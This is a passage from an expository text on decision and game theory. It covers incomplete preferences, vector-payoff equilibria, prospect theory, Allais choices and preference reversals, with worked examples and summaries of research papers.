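*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to treat two options as incomparable whenever someone will pay a little to postpone the choice. Paying rules out indifference, since an indifferent person would be wasting her money. But people may also pay because they expect to work out what they prefer. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence of this. The gap in consistency between their two groups narrowed during the experiment, apparently because subjects who had to choose were learning their own preferences by introspection. Some apparent incompleteness is therefore probably temporary.

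Another design tries to identify indifference directly. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), subjects could select several items from a menu. The experimenters later drew one menu at random and asked each subject to choose from it again. A subject lost money if she now chose an item she hadn't selected before. If she had selected the whole menu, she received a random item from it. Selecting everything is therefore sensible for someone who is indifferent among the items but risky for someone who isn't.

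Imprecise beliefs may matter more when people don't know the probabilities. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that about half of its subjects fitted a model of incomplete preferences in which a person holds several probability estimates at once. In the simplest such model, a person prefers one option to another only if it does better under every estimate. Mistakes and intransitive indifference could not explain the pattern. *Difficult Decisions* found that when choices didn't fit expected utility, they usually didn't fit very general models of complete preferences either. Subjects who made such choices also tended to randomise deliberately.

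A person's preferences can be both incomplete and intransitive. The paper *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found both in the same data. Existing models usually drop either completeness or transitivity and keep the other. Models that drop both are possible, but nobody has yet tested one that keeps the independence axiom.

### Equilibrium when payoffs have several parts

Agents often have incomplete preferences because they care about several things and have no rate of exchange between them. Shapley (1956) studied games with vector payoffs, which have a separate number for each criterion, in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*. The numbers might be amounts of ships, men and money, whose relative values are unknown. In the journal version (Shapley and Rigby, 1959), Fred Rigby added a note explaining that the paper originated when his operations research group was asked to analyse a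 combat situation in which both moving forces and hindering their movement were critical.

In Shapley's games, one player wants to raise the payoff on every criterion and the other wants to lower it, but neither has a view on which criteria matter more. They judge a mixed strategy by its expected payoff on each criterion. In a strong equilibrium, neither player can switch strategies and gain on one criterion without losing on another. A weak equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain on every criterion by switching.

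Shapley showed that we can find all of these equilibria by giving each player a set of weights and adding up the weighted criteria, which turns the game into an ordinary one. The strong equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the weighted games in which every weight is positive. For the weak equilibria, some of a player's weights may be zero, but not all. The players' weights can differ, so the weighted game need not be zero-sum even though their aims are opposed. The same result holds for vector games that aren't zero-sum.

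Half of the proof is simple. A switch that helped a player on one criterion and hurt her on none would raise her weighted total for any positive weights, so a player who already maximises such a total has no switch of this kind. The other half relies on mixed strategies. If there are two criteria, we can plot every pair of expected payoffs that a player can reach, given the other player's strategy. Because she can mix, these points fill a polygon. Her equilibrium payoffs lie on its outer edge, so we can draw a straight line that touches the polygon there without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives weights for which no other point has a higher total.

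In the following game, Row has two criteria and Column has one. Each cell gives Row's pair of payoffs, then Column's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (3, 1), 1 | (2, 2), 0 |
| Bottom | (1, 3), 0 | (3, 1), 1 |

Suppose Row gives weight w to the first criterion and 1 − w to the second. Her payoff is then 1 + 2w at top-left and bottom-right, 2 at top-right, and 3 − 2w at bottom-left.

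If w is 0.75, these payoffs are 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Row's best replies are top against left and bottom against right. Column's best replies give the same two combinations, so both are equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which Row plays top half the time and Column plays left a third of the time. The same equilibria exist for any w above one half.

If w is 0.25, the payoffs are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Row now prefers bottom against left and top against right, while Column still prefers the other two combinations. As in matching pennies, no pair of actions is a best response for both players, so only the mixed equilibrium remains. Its probabilities are the same as before. When Column plays left a third of the time, each of Row's actions gives her 7/3 on the first criterion and 5/3 on the second, so she is indifferent between them whatever the weights.

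Row's two payoffs add up to 4 in every cell, so whatever she gains on one criterion she loses on the other. If she has no weights, any strategy of hers, pure or mixed, is therefore part of an equilibrium as long as Column plays a best reply to it. For example, in one equilibrium Row plays top 90% of the time and Column plays left. This equilibrium corresponds to a weight of one half on each criterion, at which her weighted payoff is 2 in every cell.

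An analyst may still not need to know the exact weights. Shapley and Rigby point out that finding the equilibria narrows down which comparisons between criteria matter. In this game, unless the weight is exactly one half, it is enough to know whether it is above or below one half.

### Completing the preferences

*Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (Bade, 2005) extends Shapley's approach to incomplete preferences in general. A completion of a player's preferences ranks all the outcomes while keeping every preference she already has. Bade proves that the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are the union of the equilibria of all the games obtained by completing the players' preferences.

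To see why, take an equilibrium of the original game. No player prefers any outcome she could reach by switching strategies to her current one, so we can complete her preferences by ranking her current outcome above every outcome incomparable with it. She then has no reason to switch in the completed game. Conversely, any equilibrium of a completed game is an equilibrium of the original, because the completion keeps all the players' original preferences, including any preference for switching.

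The completions must keep strict preferences strict. Bich and Laraki (2015), in *Abstract Economies with Endogenous Sharing Rules*, give an example that shows why. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the second does best when the numbers add up to 1. The first player's payoff is 1 − x₁(1 − x₂), except when she chooses 0 and he chooses 1, where it is undetermined and may be either 1 or −1. If he chooses less than 1, her best reply is 0, to which his best reply is 1. The only possible equilibrium is therefore for her to choose 0 and him to choose 1. But she then strictly prefers to switch to a slightly higher number, which guarantees her 1, so the game has no equilibrium. Setting the undetermined payoff to 1 creates an equilibrium, but only by turning her strict preference into indifference.

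Weighted sums are the simplest completions, but they find every equilibrium only under a further condition. Bade requires a concave vector representation, which means roughly that a blend of two strategies does at least as well on each criterion as the average of the two. Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, give an example without this condition in which weighted sums miss an equilibrium. A player can get (4, 4), (3, 6) or (6, 3) if the other player sticks to his action. None of these is better than another on both criteria, so (4, 4) can be an equilibrium payoff. But a weighted sum ranks (4, 4) at least as high as (3, 6) only if the first criterion has a weight of at least 2/3, and at least as high as (6, 3) only if that weight is at most 1/3, so no weighted sum makes (4, 4) the player's best option.

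This equilibrium disappears if the player can randomise. A coin toss between (3, 6) and (6, 3) gives an average of (4.5, 4.5), which is better than (4, 4) on both criteria. In ordinary games, allowing mixed strategies never removes a pure equilibrium.

It isn't obvious that the player should prefer the coin toss, since she prefers neither of its possible results to (4, 4). *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom that forbids this preference. The axiom, Negative Dominance, allows her to prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that the axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. So anyone who drops completeness but keeps the rest of expected utility theory has to accept preferences like the one for the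 coin toss.

Bade applies the theorem to firms that want both profits and sales. The criteria can also represent the aims of different people. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* describes each player as an organisation whose factions bargain. The weights then depend on the factions' relative power, and the organisation may have no settled preference until the factions agree.

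### Why a player should stay at an equilibrium

Games with incomplete preferences tend to have many equilibria, because there are fewer switches that players prefer to make. Bade found that the usual ways of selecting among equilibria are less promising in these games than one would hope. Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, raise a more basic objection. If Row plays top against left, she gets (3, 1), and by switching she could get (1, 3). She prefers neither outcome to the other, so Column has no good reason to expect her to stay. Players in an ordinary mixed equilibrium also have no positive reason to keep to their probabilities, but with incomplete preferences the problem affects pure equilibria too.

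Kokkala and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that players expect an equilibrium. Each player has a set of strategies that she thinks the other might choose, without probabilities. She avoids a strategy if it is dominated, meaning that some other strategy would give her an outcome she prefers against everything in that set. If all the players know that everyone reasons this way, we can delete the dominated strategies, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on. At least one strategy always survives for each player in a finite game, but there may be none in an infinite game. For example, two players might each name a whole number in a game where the larger number wins and even a loser prefers to have named a larger number. The process then eliminates every number in turn.

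In the game between Row and Column, this method eliminates nothing, even if we learn Row's weights. It is more informative about two firms that choose how much to produce. In an example that Kokkala and colleagues take from Bade, the market price is 2 minus total output, each unit costs 1 to make, and the firms care about both profits and sales. If we know nothing about how the firms weigh profits against sales, each may produce any amount from 0 to 1. Both may even produce 1, in which case the price falls to 0 and each loses 1. This outcome isn't an equilibrium, but firms that can't coordinate might end up there.

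Suppose we then learn that both firms value a unit of profit at least as much as α units of sales:

| α | Output that a firm may choose |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| No limit (only profit matters) | 0.33 |

The range narrows towards the standard equilibrium for firms that maximise profit. Kokkala and colleagues prove that, in general, new information about preferences can eliminate strategies but never add any, as long as it doesn't contradict the old information. An analyst who uses only the preferences she is sure of will therefore not wrongly exclude a strategy.

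However, the method can keep a strategy that every completion would eliminate. Kokkala and colleagues prove this with a game that has the following structure. Suppose Row can rank wines against wines and books against books, but can't compare any wine with any book:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Good wine | Best wine |
| Middle | Best book | Good book |
| Bottom | Poor wine | Poor book |

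Bottom isn't dominated, although it looks like a bad choice. Top is better than bottom against left, but against right it gives a wine instead of a book. Middle is better than bottom against right, but against left it gives a book instead of a wine. If Row formed a preference between the poor wine and the best book, bottom would be eliminated whichever she preferred. If she preferred the wine, she would prefer every wine to every book, so top would be better than bottom in both columns. If she preferred the book, middle would be better than bottom in both columns.

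Whether Row might play bottom therefore depends on whether she has a complete ranking of wines and books. If she has one that the analyst doesn't know, she will never play bottom. Kokkala and colleagues suggest that the analyst should then keep only strategies that survive under some completion. If Row has no complete ranking, she can play bottom and still be rational by their definition.

### Computing strategies for games on graphs

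Robots usually act over many steps and have several goals that their designers may not have ranked against one another. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) studies two players who take turns moving through a graph of possible states. Their preferences concern goals that unfold over time, such as delivering one package before another. An automaton records which goals the play has met so far. Combining its state with the state of the game turns preferences about whole histories into preferences about where the play ends.

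They then rank the end states for each player. A state gets rank 0 if the player prefers no other state to it. They remove the rank 0 states, give rank 1 to the states that meet the same condition among those left, and continue until every state has a rank. The algorithm first checks whether the player can force the game into a state of rank 0 whatever the other player does. If she can't, it checks whether she can force it into rank 0 or 1, and so on. Each check takes time proportional to the size of the combined game, and the algorithm needs at most one check per rank.

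An outcome of rank 1 may be incomparable with one of rank 0, so the ranks are only one completion of the player's preferences, and a different completion might favour a different strategy. Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that when the players' preferences are completely opposed, two strategies found this way form an equilibrium. They assume in their proof that the two players' ranks add up to the same total for every outcome. This fails if three outcomes form a chain and a fourth is incomparable with all of them. The fourth has rank 0 for both players, while the two ranks of each outcome in the chain add up to 2. But the algorithm finds the best rank that a player can guarantee even without this assumption.

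Kulkarni and colleagues apply the method to two delivery drones on a five-by-five grid, with three packages and ten units of time. Both drones prefer delivering package 1 together with one of the others to delivering any single package, but they do not rank the single packages against each other. The method finds four starting cells for the second drone from which the drones can make two deliveries. From one of these cells, they do so in nine steps by meeting and exchanging packages. In a version with opposed preferences, the second drone can stop the first from delivering anything if it starts in any of three cells.

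When preferences are partly aligned, the result also depends on whether a drone will help the other when doing so leaves it no worse off. In one case, the first drone can secure its favourite outcome alone, while the second can't deliver anything without help. If the first drone is willing to help, the second does better and the first still gets its favourite outcome.

### Whether others can exploit incomplete preferences

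The woman with two job offers may also be open to exploitation. Suppose she has accepted the school job at $40,000, and the orchestra then offers her one. She has no preference between them, so she may switch. The school now offers to take her back at $39,500. She still has no preference between the two jobs at that salary, so she may switch again. She then has the job she started with, but at a salary $500 lower. Gustafsson uses a money pump of this form to argue that rational preferences are complete.

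This argument is weaker than the one against circular preferences, which led the professor to accept every trade. The woman's preferences allow her to accept both trades but don't require it, so a trader can't count on making money from her.

She can also protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she turned down earlier, a rule the philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended. When she moved to the orchestra, she turned down the school at $40,000. The school at $39,500 is worse than that, so she refuses it and stays with the orchestra, without having to decide which job is better. Sami Petersen has worked out formally how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid plans that are worse than others open to them.

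The rule makes her choices depend on her past. A woman with the same preferences and options who had been with the orchestra all along could accept the school's offer of $39,500. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. I find the assumption less convincing here than in the case of circular preferences, where keeping to a plan meant acting against a present preference. This woman can follow the rule without doing that. But to predict what a player like her will do, game theorists need to know what she has already turned down as well as which moves remain.

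The rule isn't enough when chance is involved. Suppose someone will choose between (4, 4) and (3, 6) if a coin lands heads, and between (4, 4) and (6, 3) if it lands tails. She could take (4, 4) in both cases without choosing something worse than an option she had turned down. But if she respects independence, she prefers the plan of taking the other option in both cases, which gives her (4.5, 4.5) on average. To avoid the worse plan, she has to compare whole plans before the coin lands and then carry out the one she chose.

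## Expected utility: attitudes to risk that break the theory

An agent with complete and transitive preferences can rank every lottery, but she may not rank them by expected utility. Expected utility also requires her preferences to satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which she prefers. Crawford (1990) says in *Equilibrium without Independence* that critics have attacked this axiom more often than completeness, transitivity or continuity, partly because people violate it systematically.

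### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation in 1953. In a version with dollars, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each lottery pays the following amounts in millions:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. The same people often choose D over C. They will probably win nothing with either, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of winning in return for a much larger prize.

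No utility function fits both choices. We can set the utility of winning nothing at 0, since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Choosing A over B then requires u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). Choosing D over C requires the opposite, 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

In the table, A pays the same as C on tickets 1 to 11, and B pays the same as D. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B both pay a million, while C and D both pay nothing. If independence holds, the amount two lotteries share on those tickets can't affect which one a person prefers, so anyone who chooses A over B should choose C over D.

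### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe choices like these, and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. The theory replaces utilities with a value function and probabilities with weights.

The value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now. Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, give its usual form:

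- v(x) = x^α for gains
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

The exponents lie between 0 and 1, so the second thousand dollars matters less than the first, whether gained or lost. Because λ is greater than 1, a loss matters more than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25.

The weighting function raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. One common form is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, use it in an example with γ = 0.6, which gives these weights:

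| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8% | 19% | 45% | 77% | 94% |

In the cumulative version, the best gain gets the weight of its own probability. The next best gets the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight given to the best gain. In lottery B, five million gets w(0.10) = 0.192, and one million gets w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 0.747. Winning nothing gets the remaining 0.061, so its 1% chance counts as about 6%.

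Suppose one million has a value of 1 and five million a value of 1.2. A is then worth 1, and B is worth 0.192 × 1.2 + 0.747 = 0.977. C is worth w(0.11) = 0.200, and D is worth 0.192 × 1.2 = 0.231. This person chooses A over B and D over C, as many people do. She would make the same choices for any value of five million between about 1.04 and 1.32.

This works only if the value function is nearly flat at such sums. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 from much smaller stakes. With that exponent, five million is worth about 4.1 times as much as one million, so the person chooses B over A.

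### Replications and lotteries without risk

Kahneman and Tversky based the original prospect theory on 20 choices between two options, organised into 13 contrasts. A team led by Ruggeri and Alí (2020) put the same choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting only the currencies. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* reports that 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated, though some effects were weaker. One of the effects the team tested was the special appeal of certainty, which also appears in Allais's choices.

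The patterns are well established, but researchers disagree about their cause. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the subject received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, she received the average of all the boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so valuing this one at anything other than $22.50 was a mistake.

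People tend to overvalue lotteries with a small chance of a gain and undervalue those with a large chance, as prospect theory predicts. Oprea's subjects showed this pattern about as strongly with the mirrors as with the lotteries, and those who showed it most with one tended to show it most with the other. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one, and little from people's tastes for risk.

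Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed the data, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75% of subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all subjects, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. Confusion can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, because someone who picks a random number between 0 and 25 will usually overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

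Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the original finding still holds in the careful quarter of the sample if one uses the mean, and that the median summarises these data poorly. But random answers distort the mean even more than the median, so this doesn't settle the matter. Oprea's explanation is also less plausible for the choices that Ruggeri and Alí replicated. Each offered two options, and people who answer at random split evenly between them, which weakens a pattern instead of creating one. Complexity may well explain part of how people value lotteries, but probably not most of the evidence for prospect theory.

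Expected utility predicts people's choices badly whether the weights are mistakes or part of what people want. As with noisy choices, an adviser needs to know which they are.

### Why games need players who are willing to mix

Someone who violates independence can still make single decisions, because completeness and transitivity guarantee her a best option in any finite set. In a game, she may also have to randomise, and Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists assumes she is willing to mix actions she is indifferent between.

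Independence guarantees this, and so does a weaker property called betweenness, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. Fishburn's theory, which handles circular preferences, satisfies betweenness. Phade and Anantharam prove that cumulative prospect theory satisfies it only when the weights equal the probabilities, in which case the theory reduces to expected utility.

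A person with prospect-theory preferences may prefer randomizing between two gambles to choosing either one. In Phade and Anantharam's example, Alice can take a 34% chance of $20,000 or a 17% chance of $30,000. With α = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, these are worth 969 and 932 to her. She would rather use a machine that picks the riskier gamble with probability 1/17. That gives her a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000, which is worth 1,023 to her because she overweights the 1%. Like the player with circular preferences, she has to commit to the machine's choice.

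Other people dislike mixing. Crawford describes an experiment by Coombs and Huang in which subjects ranked two lotteries and a mixture of them. Expected utility could not explain 45% of the observations. Of these, 59% fitted a liking for mixtures and 41% a dislike. In later experiments, the violations split about equally between the two. Of the two, only a dislike of mixtures threatens Nash's result, because his proof still works if players prefer them.

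### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford showed that a very simple game may have no equilibrium if a player dislikes mixing. His example is matching pennies with unequal prizes, in which Column pays Row the following amounts:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $2 | $0 |
| Tails | $0 | $1 |

As in the ordinary game, both players would have to randomise in equilibrium, but a Row player who dislikes mixing won't do so. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Crawford's argument works for any two unequal prizes. If the prizes are equal and each player shows heads half the time, neither can change the chances of winning by playing differently, so an equilibrium remains.

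For example, suppose Row values money by its amount but is pessimistic about winning it, with a weighting function w(p) = p². If Column shows heads with probability 0.414, Row is indifferent between heads and tails. Heads gives her a 41.4% chance of $2, worth 2 × 0.414² = 0.343. Tails gives her a 58.6% chance of $1, worth 0.586² = 0.343. If she tosses her coin, she has a 20.7% chance of $2 and a 29.3% chance of $1. The $2 prize gets a weight of 0.043 and the $1 prize a weight of 0.25 − 0.043 = 0.207, so the toss is worth 0.293 and she would rather choose either side outright.

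Crawford's solution is to treat a player's mixture as the other player's beliefs about what he will do. Row chooses a side without randomizing, and Column doesn't know which. In what Crawford calls an equilibrium in beliefs, each player's beliefs about the other give positive probability only to best replies, and each player knows what the other believes. Suppose Column just wants to pay as little as possible on average. He is then indifferent between the two sides if he believes that Row shows heads with probability 1/3. In equilibrium, Column holds that belief, and Row believes that Column shows heads with probability 0.414.

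Every finite game has such an equilibrium if the players' preferences are continuous. To prove this, Crawford replaces the preferences of players who dislike mixing with artificial ones that don't penalise it. The altered game has a Nash equilibrium by standard theorems. Each mixed strategy in that equilibrium is a mixture of best replies in the original game, so it can serve as the other player's belief about which best reply was chosen. If no player dislikes mixing, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide.

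This also answers the common objection that people in business don't toss coins. But the theory no longer predicts what Row will do, only what Column expects her to do, and nothing in Row's preferences makes her twice as likely to show tails as heads. Aumann and Adam Brandenburger had worked out what players who maximise expected utility must know about one another for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends their result to many other attitudes to risk, but doesn't explain how players come to share the right beliefs.

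### Agents with several objectives

Designers of artificial agents can run into the same problem without meaning to. Shapley's players had vector payoffs and no way to trade one criterion off against another. Designers often give an agent a utility function that makes these trade-offs, but then have to decide when to apply it. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice with a commuter who cares about speed and comfort and whose utility is the product of the two. She scores (0, 2) one day and (2, 0) the next. Applying the function to each trip and then averaging gives 0, while averaging the trips first, to (1, 1), and then applying the function gives 1.

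This choice can determine whether a game has an equilibrium. In an example from Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, Row chooses a number i and Column a number j, each from 0, 1 and 2. Both receive the vector (4 − i − j, i + j):

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
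| 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Each player applies a utility function to the expected vector (x, y). Row's utility is x² + y², which is higher when the two numbers are far apart. Column's is xy, which is higher when they are close together.

The two numbers add up to 4, so the expected vector is (2 − t, 2 + t), where t measures the imbalance. Row's utility is then 8 + 2t² and Column's is 4 − t². If Row's choices average a, Column's best replies are the strategies that average 2 − a, which make t = 0. If Column's choices average b, Row can get t = b − 2 by always choosing 0, or t = b by always choosing 2. At least one of these is 1 or more away from 0, so she can always get a utility of at least 10, compared with 8 when t = 0. Row therefore has a better strategy available whenever Column is playing a best reply, so the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

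If the players apply their utility functions to each outcome before averaging, the payoffs become ordinary numbers:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| 1 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| 2 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

Nash's theorem now applies. In one equilibrium, Column always chooses 1 and Row chooses 0 or 2 with equal probability. Row gets 10 either way and would get 8 by choosing 1. Column gets 3 and would average only 2 if he chose 0 or 2. If Row instead judged these strategies by the expected vector, (2, 2), she would get 8 and would want to switch to always choosing 0 or always choosing 2.

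An agent who applies her utility function to each outcome maximises expected utility, but one who applies it to the average payoff vector generally violates independence. The two methods agree when the utility function is a weighted sum. Row, who judges the average, values (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 16 each but a coin toss between them at 8, so she dislikes mixing, like Crawford's player. Ropke and colleagues prove that games between agents who judge the average vector always have an equilibrium if every utility function is continuous and quasiconcave, which here means that mixing two strategies never gives an agent less than the worse of the two. Row's function is not quasiconcave.

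Rădulescu and colleagues recommend using the average when agents play a game many times and care about their average results. Crawford's solution fits that setting badly. Row could believe that Column always chooses 1, and Column could believe that Row is equally likely to choose 0 or 2. But to keep the average unbalanced, Row would have to choose the same number round after round, and Column would soon notice which number it was.

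A mediator can sometimes create an equilibrium. Rădulescu and colleagues describe one that tells Column to choose 1 and privately tells Row to choose either 0 or 2. If the recommendations stay the same throughout and each player considers only the payoff expected under their own, neither gains by picking another number. If the mediator sends new recommendations every round and the players care about their average payoff over all of them, Row again wants to stick to one number, and the equilibrium disappears.

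### How much prospect theory changes a game

The equilibria in which every player chooses a definite action are the same under prospect theory as under expected utility, because nobody faces any risk and a player with a fixed reference point prefers more money to less. Di Gaetano, Greco and Rindone, in *On prospects and games*, find that dominant strategies also remain dominant in games with two players and two actions each, but that an equilibrium may not exist in such games without dominant strategies.

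Whether an equilibrium exists depends on how a player treats her own randomising. Metzger and Rieger assume that she weights the other players' probabilities but not her own. Every finite game then has an equilibrium, provided that any change in the reference point is continuous. *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences* also proves existence for finite games. Phade and Anantharam consider a player who can hand her choice to a machine and who weights the whole resulting lottery. They give this game:

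| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

Column maximises expected utility, and Row's weighting function has γ = 0.5. Column will mix only if Row plays top half the time. If Column plays right less than 34% of the time, Row prefers top outright. If Column plays right more often, Row wants the machine to play bottom at least 99.6% of the time. She may leave a tiny chance of top because it could win her 4 and she gives a 0.26% chance a weight of about 9%. She never wants to play top half the time, so the game has no equilibrium of this kind.

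Treating the mixture as the players' beliefs restores an equilibrium here too. Column thinks Row is equally likely to play top or bottom, and Row thinks Column plays right with probability 0.34, or 0.38 if she has no machine. If the players maximised expected utility, Row would put that probability at 0.50.

Metzger and Rieger also report that cumulative prospect theory can lead a player to choose an action that gives a lower payoff whatever the other player does. In their example, Sally chooses a certain payoff of 5 over an action that gives 6 or 7. But their value function is not zero at her reference point of 7, as Phade and Anantharam's definition requires. With a value function that is zero there, Sally chooses the better action.

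Engineers have also applied prospect theory to games with continuous choices. In *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria*, Komalan Sindhu, Le Cadre and Busic (2025) cite work on households that produce and consume electricity, and on devices that share a wireless channel. *Noncooperative Games With Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2025) proves that a class of games with uncertain payoffs has equilibria and gives conditions under which an algorithm will find them.

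The size of the change depends a lot on whether rare events matter. The two deer hunters show this when their payoffs are used as values and the weights are based on γ = 0.6. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, a hunter is indifferent when her partner goes for the deer with probability 0.58, instead of 0.50 under expected utility. With payoffs of 100, 99 and 1, she is indifferent when the chance that her partner goes for the hare is about 1 in 2,100, instead of 1 in 99 under expected utility, because she treats a very small risk of losing almost everything as if it were much larger.

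## Stability: preferences that depend on how and when they are asked for

A hunter who overweights a small risk still has one ranking of the lotteries she faces. A modeller can turn that ranking into payoffs only if she also gives the same ranking however he words the options, whatever kind of question he asks, and whenever he asks. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic calls the first condition description invariance and the second procedure invariance, and reviews decades of experiments in which people violated both.

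The strongest interpretation of these experiments is that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. Slovic's "The Construction of Preference" illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If preferences exist before anyone asks about them, as body temperature exists before anyone measures it, people may misreport them, but better methods will bring us closer to the truth. But if preferences are like the third umpire's calls, there is no existing preference for a better method to find. A later book of the same title, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes people as building preferences on the spot from whatever cues the question offers.

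Preferences that depend on how and when they are asked for are a more serious problem for game theory than noise or incompleteness. A noisy player has a fixed utility function that an observer can estimate, and a player with incomplete preferences still has settled preferences between some outcomes. Slovic claims this dependence only for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a house or a surgical treatment, but people often use game theory to analyse such decisions.

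### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

In 1973 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, with amounts in chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 chance to win 12 | 1/12 chance to lose 24 |
| $ bet | 2/12 chance to win 79 | 10/12 chance to lose 5 |

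Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Each gambler chose one bet and later stated the lowest price at which she would sell each. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher.

Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money. Suppose a gambler prefers the P bet to the $ bet, but values the P bet at 8 chips and the $ bet at 12, and will buy or sell at those prices. An experimenter can sell her the $ bet for 12, exchange it for the P bet, and buy that back for 8. She has then lost 4 chips and has no bet left. Lichtenstein and Slovic found some people who persisted in their answers and could be exploited this way.

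The economists David Grether and Charles Plott thought something must be wrong with the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible explanations that would make the reversals irrelevant to economics, including that subjects might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They raised the incentives, controlled for income and question order, let subjects say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Other economists then tried larger stakes, and one put the money on the desk in front of the subjects, but this only somewhat reduced the rate of reversals.

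A reversal could mean that the gambler's preferences are circular, or that choosing and pricing produce different preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested these explanations by adding a cash option. Suppose a subject chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. She also chooses between each bet and $5. If she takes $5 over the $ bet, she has overpriced that bet. If she takes the $ bet over $5, and $5 over the P bet, her choices are circular. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the patterns.

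One explanation for preference reversals, where people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, is that people give more weight to features that are in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so someone setting a price starts from the prize and doesn't adjust enough for the chance of not winning it. Reversals should then be rarer when the prizes aren't money, and Slovic reports that they fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. The explanation also predicts reversals when there is no risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, subjects chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

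The gap can be much larger in questions of public policy. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over a cheaper one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. An agent that asked its owner to choose would therefore infer very different preferences from one that asked her to state a trade-off.

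### Descriptions and irrelevant numbers

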